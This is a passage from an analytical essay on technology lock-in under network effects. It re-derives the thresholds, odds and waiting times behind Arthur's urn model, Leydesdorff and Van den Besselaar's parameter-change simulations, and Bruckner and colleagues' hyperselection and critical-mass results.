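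Keilbach and Posch (1998), in *Network Externalities and the Dynamics of Markets*, found the same dividing line by analysing demand. They used an elasticity, the percentage change in demand for a technology when its share rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is always below one for every technology, the market has a single predictable outcome, and technologies with identical demand coexist. If it is always above one, only one technology survives. When prices do not change, this elasticity equals g. Gottfried (2024), in *Theory and Application of a Pólya Urn with Non-Linear Feedback*, describes the same two possibilities for urns in general. Depending on the form of the feedback, either a randomly chosen winner gains a monopoly or the urn approaches a limit that chance does not affect.

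Prices enter the same calculation. Suppose that a 1% rise in market share increases demand by 1.2% through the network, which on its own would lead to monopoly. If the firm also uses its stronger position to raise its price by 0.2%, and each 1% price increase reduces demand by 1.5%, the combined elasticity is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the technologies coexist. Keilbach and Posch note that one technology can also take the market without any network effects, as can happen if a leader's costs fall and it passes the saving on. Dosi and colleagues suppose that firms cut prices until they reach a certain share and raise them beyond it. Such pricing would reinforce a lead at first and then limit it.

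Varied tastes among adopters do not always prevent a market from tipping. According to Ciccone and Costain (2002), variety weakens positive feedback in either/or choices in two ways. Some people have preferences so strong that other people's choices do not affect them, and the population as a whole responds more smoothly than any one person would. These effects can still leave some feedback in place. In the example with k = 3, adopters' tastes vary widely and the market still tips.

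### Why shared markets settle slowly

Although two technologies can coexist, markets with network effects seldom settle into a stable division. Bassanini and Dosi attribute this to the speed at which markets converge. They proved that a market can approach monopoly faster than it approaches any division in which both technologies survive.

In the urn model, market shares settle more slowly when two technologies share the market than when one takes all of it. Once everybody chooses A, the number of B's users stops changing and B's share falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of adopters, so ten times as many adopters cut it to a tenth. In a shared market each adopter may still choose either technology, so chance keeps moving the shares. For smooth adoption functions, Dosi and Kaniovski give the distance from the crossing as proportional to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a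 hundred times as many adopters. Convergence is slower still if the curve's slope at the crossing is above one half, because the pull back towards the crossing is then so weak that the distance shrinks only as n to the power (slope − 1). With k = 1.8, the slope at an even split is 0.9, and halving an early deviation takes about a thousand times as many adopters.

In the extreme case of the buyers who copied a single user 99 times in a hundred, the market must eventually settle at 50/50. But the slope is 0.98, so an early deviation shrinks by only about a sixth between the hundredth adopter and the millionth. If A had won 80% of the first hundred adopters by chance, its expected share of the first million would be about 75%.

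Bassanini and Dosi argue that in industries where technology changes quickly, conditions will usually change before a shared market has had time to settle. Stable monopolies should therefore be more common than stable divisions, which matches the observation that prompted their work. The argument is most convincing where network effects are nearly strong enough to tip the market. Where tastes are varied and network effects weak, the share after 10,000 adopters is normally within a percentage point or two of its long-run value, so the market would look stable. Slow convergence alone therefore can't explain why stable divisions are rare. Either feedback in actual markets is usually strong, or the adoption function keeps changing.

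### Networks of neighbours

In practice, adopters benefit more from some users than from others, unlike in the examples so far. People type on the keyboards used in their own country and exchange files mainly with their own colleagues. The users who matter to them may be a small part of the installed base and may have chosen a different technology from the majority elsewhere.

Two countries of equal size, each with k = 3, can keep different leading technologies if users at home count for 95% of the network effect and users abroad for 5%. If early accidents favoured A in one country and B in the other, A's share can settle at 89% in the first and 11% in the second. Users abroad reduce the leader's share in each country, but not by enough to displace it. If users abroad count for more than about 12%, this division becomes unstable, and the same technology comes to dominate both countries.

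Bassanini and Dosi use this balance between domestic and international effects to explain why a single video recorder format spread everywhere, but French typists kept the AZERTY keyboard while most other countries use QWERTY. The world market had the opportunity to converge in both cases, and neither result required a regulator to intervene.

Mathematicians had conjectured that in a model of several interacting urns with strong reinforcement, any amount of interaction would let one colour take over every urn. Qin (2023) disproved this. Connecting two markets therefore does not guarantee that they end up with the same technology. In the example of the two countries, whether they adopt the same technology depends on the strength of the connection.

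Inside a single country, whether pockets last depends on how people respond to their neighbours. In the voter model, which Castaldi and Dosi describe, people have fixed locations and repeatedly copy their neighbours' choices, so unlike Arthur's adopters they can change their minds. If they live along a line or on a flat grid and each copies one neighbour at random, clusters form, but their borders keep shifting, and a finite population eventually agrees on a single choice. This rule is the local equivalent of Pólya's urn, because the chance of choosing A equals A's share among the neighbours.

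Borders between the two technologies can hold if people instead follow the majority of their neighbours. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours and switches only if at least three of them use the other technology, a lone user of B surrounded by users of A switches immediately. But a three-by-three block of B users is stable however many people outside it use A, because each corner user has two neighbours using B and each edge user has three. The block survives even if one corner user switches to A, since the users next to that corner still have two neighbours using B. A two-by-two block is more vulnerable. If one member switches, the two next to that person each have three neighbours using A, so they switch, and then the last member does too.

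## What a locked-in market withstands when its parameters change

A small block of B users can survive on a grid because its members count only their neighbours. Arthur's basic model has no such protection, so once A is locked in, B can recover only if the payoffs change, for example because B improves or people care less about what others use. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar simulated such changes to see which would break a lock-in.

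The simulation started with the payoffs of the worked example (0.6 for a natural preference and 0.01 for each earlier user). Some parameters were changed once the market had more than 2,000 adopters and A held two-thirds of it. A tenfold improvement in B made no difference, and neither did thousandfold changes in the network effects. But removing the network effect for one type of adopter restored balance, and in a slightly different version of the model, B took over the market after one parameter was halved.

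The barrier inequality explains all of these results once the new parameters are put into it. If A leads by d when the parameters change, S-types keep choosing A only if s·d > b_S − a_S, and R-types only if r·d > b_R − a_R. If both conditions hold, the lock-in continues. If only the R-types' condition holds, R-types choose A, S-types choose B, and the lead resumes its random walk. If neither holds, everyone chooses B and the lock-in reverses. The simulated outcomes below come from Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar. The thresholds, odds and waiting times are derived from their published parameters, assuming each change is permanent.

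### How far ahead A is when the change comes

When the parameters change, A leads by at least 667 users, which is its lead when it holds two-thirds of a market of 2,000. The lead is usually much larger. B stops gaining users at lock-in, which comes on average at the 3,600th adopter. A market that locks in at that point has 1,770 users of B, so A needs 3,540 users to hold two-thirds. The parameters then change at the 5,310th adopter, when A leads by 1,770. A also has a large lead if the market locks in very early, because B has so few users. If lock-in comes at the 700th adopter, B stays at 320 users, and A leads by 1,360 when the market reaches 2,000. The lead is close to its minimum only when lock-in happens near the 1,400th adopter.

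A variance formula in *Energy-constrained random walk with boundary replenishment* (2023) gives lock-in times a standard deviation of about 2,900 adopters in this case, nearly as large as the mean. Among markets that lock in to A, about half have a lead above 1,400 when the parameters change, and only about one in ten has a lead below 800.

When A leads by 667, S-types are better off by 6.07 choosing A, although they naturally prefer B by 0.6. At a lead of 1,400, the margin is 13.4. A change has to overcome a margin of this size to break the lock-in.

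### A much better rival

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar first simulated a technological breakthrough in B by multiplying its natural payoff by ten for both types of adopter and dividing A's by ten. Later they changed all the relevant parameters by "yet another order of magnitude", which probably means the values in the last column of this table.

| | Original | Tenfold change | Further tenfold change |
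|---|---|---|---|
| R-types' natural payoffs from A and B | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 and 2 | 0.008 and 20 |
| S-types' natural payoffs from A and B | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.02 and 8 | 0.002 and 80 |
| S-types choose B if A's lead is below | 60 | 798 | about 8,000 |
| R-types choose B if A's lead is below | −60 (B leads by 60) | 192 | about 2,000 |

After the tenfold change, even R-types would choose B if nobody had yet adopted either technology. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar nevertheless found that the change "never" affected the lock-ins, and concluded that a lock-in prevents a superior technology from overtaking the established one.

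The table suggests that the breakthrough would reopen only about one in ten of the markets locked in to A, because S-types go back to B only if A's lead is below 798, and the lead is usually larger. In the reopened markets, R-types stay with A because its lead is still far above their own threshold of 192. The lead then wanders between the two thresholds, but it starts much closer to 798 and usually climbs back there, which locks the market in to A again. B would win about one in a hundred of the markets that had locked in to A. In ten simulations, about five would lock in to A, and there is about a 60% chance that the breakthrough would reopen none of them.

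"Never" therefore reflects the size of the lead at the moment chosen for the breakthrough. If B had improved as much within about 130 adopters of lock-in, both types would have chosen it immediately and the lock-in would have reversed. Within about 740 adopters, at least the S-types would have returned to B.

The further tenfold change did break the lock-ins. If A's lead is below about 2,000, both types choose B and the market reverses. If it is between 2,000 and 8,000, only S-types return to B, and both technologies go on being chosen. When A holds two-thirds of the market, its lead is a third of the total, so a lead of 2,000 requires about 6,000 adopters. This explains why Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, in runs of 20,000 adopters, saw a return to balance only when the market was large enough. About a third of A's lock-ins come late enough to produce a lead of more than 2,000, and the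 other two-thirds should reverse. Leydesdorff (2000) pointed out in *The triple helix* that the market that returned to balance was the rightmost curve on their graph. The change came latest in that market, so its return to balance is what the threshold predicts.

This kind of balance may not last. A market with a lead of 2,500 is open again, with one barrier 500 below the lead and the other 5,500 above it. B eventually wins such a market about 92% of the time, after an average of 2.75 million adopters. A simulation of 20,000 adopters would almost never show B winning.

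Where the lock-in reversed, market shares followed the same curve as in an ordinary lock-in to B. Leydesdorff compared this with J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry's study of seventeen technological substitutions, such as synthetic for natural fibres, in which the rate of substitution did not change once it had begun. The resemblance is weak evidence for the model because Leydesdorff's printed program plots A's share of all adoptions so far. That share falls gradually even though all new adopters in the model choose B from the same moment, whereas in most real substitutions new buyers switch gradually.

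### Why balance was possible at all

Arthur argued that a subsidy to the excluded technology would be either too small to matter or large enough to drive out the leader. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar found a wide range between these two outcomes because of how they improved B. Multiplying B's natural payoff by a hundred gives S-types an extra 79 and R-types an extra 20, so A needs very different leads to keep the two types.

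Suppose instead that B improves by the same amount for everyone, as with a flat subsidy. When A leads by 1,770, an improvement of less than 17.1 changes nobody's choice, and one of more than 18.3 makes everyone choose B. Only an improvement between those two figures reopens the market. This range is always 1.2 wide because R-types prefer A by 0.6 and S-types prefer B by 0.6. At a lead of 160 the range runs from 1.0 to 2.2, which a government might achieve by careful estimation. At a lead of 14,160 it runs from 141.0 to 142.2, which requires precision better than 1%. Arthur's "razor-edge" therefore describes a flat subsidy well when the technology is far behind, but less well soon after lock-in.

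Even a subsidy within the range only restarts the original contest. The two barriers are again 120 apart, so one technology or the other locks in after an average of at most 3,600 further adopters. To keep both technologies in use for longer, a government would have to keep adjusting the subsidy as the lead changed, or favour the two types of adopter differently.

### A rival that keeps improving

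In these simulations B improves once, while A's lead keeps growing. Each new user of A adds 0.01 to its advantage, so a breakthrough that is slightly too small when it arrives falls further short with every sale of A. A rival that kept improving could catch up, but it would have to gain more than 0.01 for each new adopter of A. Since nobody would be buying the rival in the meantime, those gains would have to come from research or from use in another market.

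Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, put continuing improvement into a model of a different kind. A technology with market share x and quality f gains share at the rate

λ·x·(f − f̄),

where f̄ is the average quality of all the technologies, weighted by their market shares, and λ sets how quickly buyers respond to differences in quality. If quality is fixed, the best technology takes the whole market. Cantner and Vannuccini then let each technology improve more slowly the larger its share. The technologies overtook one another repeatedly, and in a simulation with two of them the shares settled well short of monopoly.

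They concluded that lock-in is usually temporary, but their result assumes that leaders improve more slowly than followers, and their model has no installed base whose value to newcomers keeps growing. The model shows how a quality advantage can erode. The lead in Arthur's model is harder to erode, because improving B doesn't shrink it until the improvement is large enough to change someone's choice.

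### Network effects that belong to adopters

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar next kept the natural payoffs fixed and changed the network effects, which Arthur's payoff table labels r for one type of adopter and s for the other. With A locked in, they divided r by a thousand and multiplied s by a thousand. The lock-ins survived, and the researchers described the system as robust against dramatic changes of this sort.

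Neither change could have helped B, however. R-types already prefer A, so they would choose it even if r were zero. Only S-types might go back to B, and raising s strengthens the lock-in by making them care more about being with the majority. When s is 10, they choose A even if it leads by only one adopter.

Lowering s has the opposite effect. S-types return to B when s·d falls below 0.6, so s must fall by a factor of the lead divided by 60, which is about 11 at a lead of 667 and about 30 at a lead of 1,770. If Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar had applied their thousandfold cut to s instead of r, it would have reopened nearly every market.

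If a cut in s only just reopens the market, A will probably lock in again. Suppose A leads by 1,770 and s falls fortyfold, to 0.00025. The S-types' barrier moves to an A lead of 2,400, which is 630 away, while the R-types' barrier stays at a B lead of 60, which is 1,830 away. A then locks in again about three times in four. If s instead falls a thousandfold, the S-types' barrier moves to an A lead of 60,000, and A's chance of locking in again is 3%.

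The researchers also tested the extreme case where s is zero and S-types do not care at all what other people use. S-types choose B from then on, R-types continue to choose A, and new adopters split evenly. With a lead of 1,770 at the 5,310th adopter, A's share of all adoptions drifts down from 67% to about 59% by the 10,000th adopter and 54% by the 20,000th. Leydesdorff explained that the barrier, (b_S − a_S)/s, disappears when s is zero because s is in the denominator. The same formula shows that the barrier moves steadily further away as s shrinks, with no sudden change at zero. For any market of realistic size, a barrier at 60,000 is much the same as none.

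But R-types value other users as much as before, so their barrier remains, and they will choose B if it ever gets more than 60 ahead. The lead is now a random walk with a single barrier, and *A First Look at First-Passage Processes* (Redner, 2022) shows that such a walk is certain to reach it. Setting s to zero therefore eventually locks the market in to B, since A no longer has a barrier to reach.

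Reaching the barrier would take a very long time. Redner's formula gives the median time as 1.1 times the square of the distance, divided by a diffusion constant that equals one half for a coin-toss walk. From a lead of 1,770, the distance to the barrier is 1,830, so the median is about 7.4 million adopters. The average is infinite. With two barriers, the average wait is the product of their distances, which becomes infinite when one barrier is moved infinitely far away. The cause is a small number of extremely long waits. Once the number of adopters is large, quadrupling it only halves the proportion of markets that are still open, and this decline is too slow for the average to be finite. *An elementary derivation of first and last return times of 1D random walks* (2015) shows, by counting the possible paths, that the average is infinite even for a walk that only has to return to its starting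 point, so the distance to the barrier is not the reason.

"Return to balance" is a fair description of the simulation results with s at zero, because a market of a few tens of thousands of buyers has practically no chance of reaching B's barrier. It is less accurate for a consumer product with tens of millions of buyers.

Roedenbeck and Nothnagel removed both barriers by switching off the network effects for all adopters as soon as the market had locked in, which amounts to setting r and s to zero together. The market went back to a pure random walk, and the long-run split was again even. They got the same result when adopters had a continuous range of tastes instead of two types, and concluded that a lock-in lasts only as long as increasing returns continue. In their version the balance is permanent because neither type has any reason to follow a majority.

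### Network effects that belong to technologies

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar then asked whether the network effect should belong to the adopter or to the technology. In a second version of the model, everyone gains r from each user of A and s from each user of B. At the start r and s are equal, which makes the two versions identical, so the market locks in as before. But the second version responds very differently to change: when the researchers halved r to 0.005, lock-ins to A immediately became lock-ins to B.

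In a market of several thousand people the network payoffs are so large that natural preferences of 0.6 hardly count. Newcomers choose A as long as r·n_A is greater than s·n_B, or in other words as long as

r/s > n_B/n_A.

When A has two-thirds of the market, it has twice as many users as B, so the tipping ratio is exactly one half. Halving r at that share, as the study did, therefore put the market exactly at its tipping point.

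At that point the two networks are equally valuable, so adopters follow their natural preferences. R-types choose A and S-types choose B. But each new user of A now adds only 0.005 to the value of its network, while each new user of B adds 0.01, so B gains 0.005 on A with every pair of adopters. After about 240 adopters the gap reaches 0.6, and R-types start choosing B too. On a graph of 10,000 adopters this shift looks instantaneous.

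If r had fallen by 40% instead of half, A's network would still have been the more valuable at two-thirds of the market, and every further adopter would have strengthened it. Halving r would not have displaced A at a higher share either. At 90%, A has nine times as many users as B, so the tipping ratio is one ninth. Some of Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar's own markets should have been well above two-thirds, because a market that locks in before about the 1,300th adopter gives A more than 69% by the 2,000th. About one in five of A's lock-ins happens this early and would have survived the halving. The researchers do not mention any survivors, but a handful of runs could easily contain none.

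Raising s has the same effect as lowering r, since only their ratio matters. One suggestion is that s might rise gradually, as new generations of adopters come to value B's network more. In either case, the rival's network would gain value even though nobody was joining it.

In this version, changing the technologies' parameters did not restore balance. If r is smaller than s, B's network gains on A's whenever adopters choose both in equal numbers, so the market passes quickly through the range in which the two types choose differently. The researchers restored balance only by adding a rule that adopters ignore small differences in market share, though setting both r and s to zero would also restore it, as it does in the other version.

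The next table compares the changes for a market that locked in at the 3,600th adopter, with B stuck at 1,770 users. Its figures are all derived from the published parameters. Each column shows one change alone, and the last two leave the natural payoffs unchanged.

| Adopters so far | A's share | A's lead | Natural advantage B needs | Cut in s that brings S-types back, if network effects belong to adopters | Cut in r that reverses the lock-in, if they belong to technologies |
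|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,310 | 67% | 1,770 | about 18 | 30-fold | 2-fold |
| 7,080 | 75% | 3,540 | about 35 | 59-fold | 3-fold |
| 17,700 | 90% | 14,160 | about 142 | 236-fold | 9-fold |

Every kind of escape becomes harder as A's sales accumulate, but at different rates. In the technologies' version, cutting r is by far the easiest escape because it lowers the value of A's network without changing B's. In the adopters' version, cutting s lowers the value of both networks to S-types, but A's network is still larger, so S-types keep choosing A until they hardly care about networks.

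### What "robust" means

Leydesdorff summarised the simulations by saying that lock-ins are robust against changes in parameter values "by orders of magnitude". This is a misleading measure of a lock-in's strength. Raising R-types' natural payoff from B from 0.2 to 2 is a tenfold change, but it adds only 1.8 to a payoff that must overcome a network advantage of at least 6.67. Shortly after lock-in, the same change would have easily outweighed the network advantage.

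A better measure is the S-types' margin, s·d − (b_S − a_S), which is what they would lose by going back to B. It is close to zero at lock-in and grows by s with every new adopter. A lock-in withstands any change that takes away less than this margin, so its robustness depends on the size and timing of the change. In 1983, Arthur claimed only that marginal subsidies and taxes could not reverse a lock-in.

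Once a market has locked in to A, it withstands any change in the proportions of R-types and S-types, because even people who prefer B choose A. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that suited conditions when people first adopted it and stayed in use after conditions changed. His examples were FORTRAN, the programming language of the 1950s, and the American colour television system. He suggested treating such a case as a run of R-types followed by an endless run of S-types. With the parameters of the worked example, if the first 61 adopters are R-types and everyone after them is an S-type, all of the S-types choose A. If only 50 R-types arrive before the change, all of the S-types choose B.

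### A confusion between the two versions

Later papers conflate the two versions of the model. In *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) print Arthur's original table, in which r and s belong to types of adopter, but describe r as the network effect of the winning technology and s as that of the losing one. Leydesdorff had used similar wording in 2000. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff write that a strong reduction in r or increase in s, even by orders of magnitude, is unlikely to change a locked-in market. This is true if r and s belong to adopters but false if they belong to the technologies, as the wording implies. In that case, halving r is enough to change the market when A has two-thirds of it.

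Setting s = 0 returns the simulated market to balance because S-types stop valuing either network. The paper treats s as the losing technology's network parameter, and infers that a firm that has lost the competition may have to destroy its own network effects. But if B's network becomes worthless while A's keeps its value, B is worse off. When A leads by 1,770, an S-type gets 35.6 from A and 18.5 from B. Without its network, B gives only 0.8, and A's advantage doubles from about 17 to about 35.

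Dolfsma and Leydesdorff's example is the video game company Sega, which decided that its 32-bit Saturn console would not play games made for its very successful 16-bit Genesis. They say that Sega thereby set its s to zero. They also report that Sega later stopped making consoles, and that Microsoft drew on Sega's popular games when it launched the Xbox against Sony's PlayStation. One company's history has many causes, but Sega's fits the technologies' version better than theirs. Sega gave up the value of its existing network and lost its place in the market, while Microsoft tried to acquire a network that people already valued.

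An example in Leydesdorff's earlier paper is consistent with this. He expected the network effects of VHS, the dominant video recorder format, to disappear once people could download films from the internet. In the technologies' version, such a fall in the winner's network effect does open the market to a rival. A challenger would gain by making the leader's network less valuable or its own more valuable, but not by dissolving its own.

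## How market size changes the chance of lock-in and of escape

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff also concluded from Arthur's model that lock-in is easier to prevent in larger markets. Arthur's own result seems to imply the opposite, because a longer sequence of adopters gives the lead more time to drift to a barrier. The two claims use "market size" in different senses. The term can mean the number of people who choose over time, the total against which buyers judge a lead, the number of users in a closed group, or the number of people who have not chosen yet.

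### More arrivals

In the worked example, with barriers at a lead of 60, about 12% of markets lock in within 1,000 adopters and 96% within 10,000. Splitting one market of 10,000 into ten separate markets of 1,000 would therefore leave most of them open, as long as buyers cared only about users in their own market.

Escape also gets harder as more adopters join after lock-in, since each increases the leader's lead by one. The simulated breakthrough fits this pattern, because it let B take over completely in smaller markets but only restored balance in markets past about 6,000 adopters.

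### When buyers judge a lead as a share

A lead of 60 is easy to notice in a market of 200 but hard to notice in a market of 20,000, where it gives the leader a share of only 50.15%. In Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar's simulation, buyers therefore notice which technology is ahead only if the gap exceeds 5% of the market, meaning a split wider than 52.5 to 47.5. Otherwise, they follow their natural preferences.

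S-types now switch to A only if A's lead exceeds both 60 and 0.05n, where n is the number of adopters so far. This barrier stays at 60 until the 1,200th adopter, then rises by one for every 20 further adopters. As explained earlier, a random walk may never reach a barrier that grows faster than the square root of n, and this one grows in proportion to n.

A second rule concerns reluctance. Buyers notice every difference, but abandon their natural preference only for a gain of at least 5%. An S-type therefore chooses A if

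0.2 + 0.01·n_A > 1.05 × (0.8 + 0.01·n_B).

Writing n_A as (n + d)/2 and n_B as (n − d)/2 turns this into

d > 62 + 0.024n.

This barrier starts slightly further out than the original and begins moving immediately. The table compares both barriers with the typical lead in a market where everyone follows a natural preference.

| Adopters so far | Typical lead | Barrier in Arthur's model | Barrier with 5% perception | Barrier with 5% gain |
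|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 72 |
| 1,200 | 35 | 60 | 60 | 92 |
| 5,000 | 71 | 60 | 250 | 184 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 500 | 306 |
| 20,000 | 141 | 60 | 1,000 | 550 |

Under the perception rule, about one market in six locks in by the 1,200th adopter, while the barrier is still at 60. A few more lock in soon afterwards, bringing the total to about one in five. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar report ten runs, of which nine stayed open. If the true chance of lock-in is one in five, ten runs would produce one lock-in or none more than a third of the time, so their simulation is consistent with the calculation. But their remark that lock-ins "virtually disappear" is too strong. For the 5% gain rule, they report similar results, with an occasional lock-in during the early swings in market share, and the formula gives a lock-in chance of about one in ten.

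The 5% threshold is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If buyers could notice a gap of 1%, the barrier would stay at 60 until the 6,000th adopter, and about 84% of markets would lock in before it moved. The result also depends heavily on the strength of network effects. If each user added 0.02 instead of 0.01, the barrier would start at 30, and even with a 5% threshold about 44% of markets would lock in before it began to move at the 600th adopter.

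The assumption that buyers ignore such gaps is more plausible for small leads than for large ones. After 10,000 adoptions, a typical lead of 100 is worth 1.0 to an S-type, against a natural preference of 0.6 for B. An S-type who stays with B therefore gives up 0.4 out of a total payoff of about 50, which a buyer could easily overlook. At a lead of just under 500, an S-type who stays with B gives up about 4.4, or 9% of the payoff, and overlooking that is less plausible. The perception rule is more suitable for benefits that buyers can judge only from reported market shares than for benefits they experience directly, such as a better choice of software.

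### Does a larger market stay open more easily?

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff reason that the lead needed for lock-in is a fixed number of adopters, so it becomes a smaller percentage of the market as adoption spreads. New buyers then find it harder to tell which technology is ahead and choose by their own preferences. The argument depends on buyers perceiving the lead relative to the size of the market, because in Arthur's model S-type buyers switch at the same lead whatever the market's size.

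Even with the rule, having more future buyers does not lower the overall chance of lock-in, which is about 12% in a market that ends after 1,000 adopters and about 20% in one that never ends. But a market that stays open becomes less likely to lock in as more buyers adopt. If neither technology has won by the 5,000th adopter, the chance that either ever will is at most about one in a thousand. By the 10,000th, it is roughly one in a million.

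They therefore advise a government that wants to keep both technologies in use to act early, for example by conspicuously buying the technology that seems to be losing. In Arthur's basic model, a purchase shifts the odds by the same amount whenever it comes, as long as the market is open. But with the perception rule, early purchases count for more, because a market that is still open at the 10,000th adopter needs little help to stay open.

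Dolfsma and Leydesdorff also suggest enlarging the market, either by opening it geographically or by allowing new uses for the technologies. Whether this helps depends on how buyers compare networks. Suppose ten countries, each with 1,000 adopters and no winner yet, merge their markets. Some countries lean towards A and others towards B, and the combined lead is typically about 80. If buyers compare the absolute number of adopters, a lead of 60 is still enough for lock-in, so a little under half of such mergers lock in immediately and most of the rest do so soon after. If buyers ignore gaps below 5%, the lead needed in the combined market of 10,000 is 500, and lock-in is practically impossible.

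A further proposal is to keep information about market shares from adopters as far as possible, which amounts to raising the 5% threshold. The proposal does not account for buyers who cannot see which network is larger and may join the smaller one when they would have preferred the other. Large customers can act against lock-in without such secrecy. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff give the examples of airlines that buy from both Airbus and Boeing and governments that buy Linux to counter the dominance of Windows. Such customers may accept a more expensive or technically inferior product to avoid depending on a single supplier.

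The perception rule can also halt a reversal halfway. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar combined it with the halved network effect that had turned lock-ins to A into lock-ins to B. As everyone chooses B, the gap between the technologies shrinks below 5%. Buyers then go back to their natural preferences, new adoptions split evenly, and the market stays near balance. The researchers applied the rule only once the market had 10,000 adopters, since otherwise few markets would have locked in. A market therefore returns to balance only if the gap is still below 5% at that point or narrows to that later. The model's parameters imply that about a quarter of the lock-ins to A happen late enough for this. In the others, B is already too far ahead when the rule takes effect.

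### A fixed number of users

In the cases so far, each adopter chose once and the number of adopters kept growing. By contrast, a bus company or a small industry has a roughly fixed number of vehicles or plants and replaces them one at a time. Here users can change technology, and a challenger grows only by taking users from the incumbent.

*Nonlinear stochastic effects of substitution* (Bruckner, Ebeling and colleagues, 1996) models such a population of N production plants and compares two kinds of growth. If a technology grows in proportion to its number of users, each user attracts converts at a constant rate, and chance aside, the better technology always replaces the worse one, however few users it starts with. If a technology grows in proportion to the square of its number of users, each user attracts more converts as the technology spreads. With these increasing returns, the outcome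 depends heavily on how many users each technology starts with.

Let a be the growth rate of the old technology and b that of the new one. With i users on the new technology, it gains users at a rate proportional to b·i²·(N − i) and loses them at a rate proportional to a·(N − i)²·i. Gains exceed losses only if b·i is greater than a·(N − i), or

i > N/(1 + b/a).

A newcomer's critical mass is the number of users beyond which it grows without further help. If the new technology is twice as good as the old one and there are 200 plants, the critical mass is 67. If it starts with only ten plants, it must be about nineteen times as good to grow. When chance plays no role, a newcomer that starts below the critical mass always disappears, which is called hyperselection. According to *Modelling Selforganization and Innovation Processes in Networks*, the idea comes from the theory of molecular evolution,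 where it was used to explain why all life shares one genetic code.

The critical mass here falls as the new technology gets better. Witt similarly claimed in 1997 that superior standards have a smaller critical mass and so easily displace inferior ones. *Network Externalities, Critical Masses and Converters* counters that compatibility with the existing standard also matters, so a more efficient technology does not necessarily have the smaller critical mass.

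Chance changes the picture, since users switch one at a time and a newcomer may have a run of luck. The probability that it takes over from a single user can be worked out in a few lines. With i users, its next change is a loss rather than a gain with odds of

(a/b) × (N − i)/i.

Let h(i) be the probability of an eventual takeover from i users, so that h(0) = 0 and h(N) = 1. Because h(i) is the average of its two neighbours, weighted by the chances of a gain and a loss, each step up in h equals the previous step multiplied by those odds:

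h(i + 1) − h(i) = (a/b) × ((N − i)/i) × [h(i) − h(i − 1)].

The first step is h(1), the probability we want. The second is h(1) × (a/b)(N − 1), the third is h(1) × (a/b)²(N − 1)(N − 2)/2, and so on. These are the terms of the binomial expansion of (1 + a/b)^(N−1), each multiplied by h(1). All the steps together must add up to h(N) − h(0) = 1, so

h(1) = (1 + a/b)^−(N−1).

If the new technology is twice as good, the chance is 1.5^−4, or about 0.20, in a population of 5 and 1.5^−19, or about 0.0005, in a population of 20. The table compares this with the case in which growth is proportional to the number of users, where population size hardly matters.

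| Users in the population | Twice as good, growth proportional to users | Twice as good, growth proportional to users squared | Ten times as good, growth proportional to users squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 91% |
| 5 | 52% | 20% | 68% |
| 10 | 50% | 2.6% | 42% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.05% | 16% |
| 50 | 50% | about 2 in a billion | 0.9% |

If a new user takes up the challenger each time the last one gives it up, the challenger will eventually succeed, after an average of 1/h(1) attempts. That is about 5 attempts in the population of 5 and about 2,200 in the population of 20. Bruckner and colleagues show a simulation with 20 plants in which a challenger three times as good succeeds after several failures. The formula gives about one chance in 240 for each attempt, so most such runs would take far longer.

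### Starting with more than one user

Under Bruckner and colleagues' general formula, a newcomer with m initial users has the same chance of taking over as N − 1 coin tosses have of producing fewer than m heads, where each toss lands heads with probability a/(a + b). The average number of heads is almost exactly the critical mass, and the actual number varies around it by chance.

With 200 plants and a technology twice as good, the average is 66 heads and a typical deviation is about 7. Starting with 67 plants gives an even chance of success, 75 gives about 90%, and 65 gives about 40%. Ten plants would have an even chance only if the technology were about twenty times as good. A large population therefore still has a critical mass, but chance makes it less exact. Bruckner and colleagues concluded that under this kind of growth a niche, meaning a small separate area of competition, is the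 only real way past hyperselection. They had in mind populations well below 100.

Aigle, Marz and Scharnhorst (2009), in *Designing Survival Strategies for Propulsion Innovations*, turned the formula into a rule of thumb for engine makers. The population should be as small as possible, and the number of initial users and the technology's advantage as large as possible. They also showed that the odds depend on population size even when the initial share of users is fixed. A technology 1.5 times as good as its rival that starts with half the users has about a 70% chance of winning in a population of 10 and a nearly 100% chance in a population of 100.

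A small population therefore helps a challenger that starts below its critical mass and harms one that starts above it. It also makes it easier for an inferior technology to win. A newcomer half as good as the incumbent takes over a population of 5 about once in 80 attempts, but a population of 20 only about once in a billion. A government that protects niches to help new technologies spread will therefore also help some inferior ones.

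### From a niche to the whole market

Winning a niche does little to help a technology win the larger market unless it can spread beyond the niche. Suppose a newcomer is twice as good as the established technology, takes over a group of 5 users, and then enters a market of 200. It needs about 67 users there but has only 5, so it will almost certainly fail. *Modelling Selforganization and Innovation Processes in Networks* suggests moving from one niche to another or letting the niche grow.

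We can use the formula to calculate how much this helps. If the group doubles each time the newcomer wins it, the newcomer starts each round with half of the users.

| Group size | Newcomer's users at the start | Chance of taking over this group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 86% |
| 20 | 10 | 94% |
| 40 | 20 | 98% |
| 80 and above | at least half | about 99.9% or more |

The chance of winning every round, up to a market of 200, is about 16%. A single user who entered the full market at once would have around a one in 10^35 chance of winning. But the group must grow gradually. If the first group grew from 5 to 15, the newcomer would start the second round with only a third of the users, and its chance of winning that round would fall from 86% to 48%.

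A niche can lower the critical mass a challenger needs, even without luck. Bruckner and colleagues also consider mixed growth, in which part of a technology's appeal does not depend on its number of users. If each user adds 0.01 to a technology's appeal, an incumbent with 20 users gains 0.2 in appeal from its network, and one with 2,000 users gains 20. A challenger whose own qualities give it slightly more than 0.2 in extra appeal can displace the first incumbent without any existing users, but not the second.

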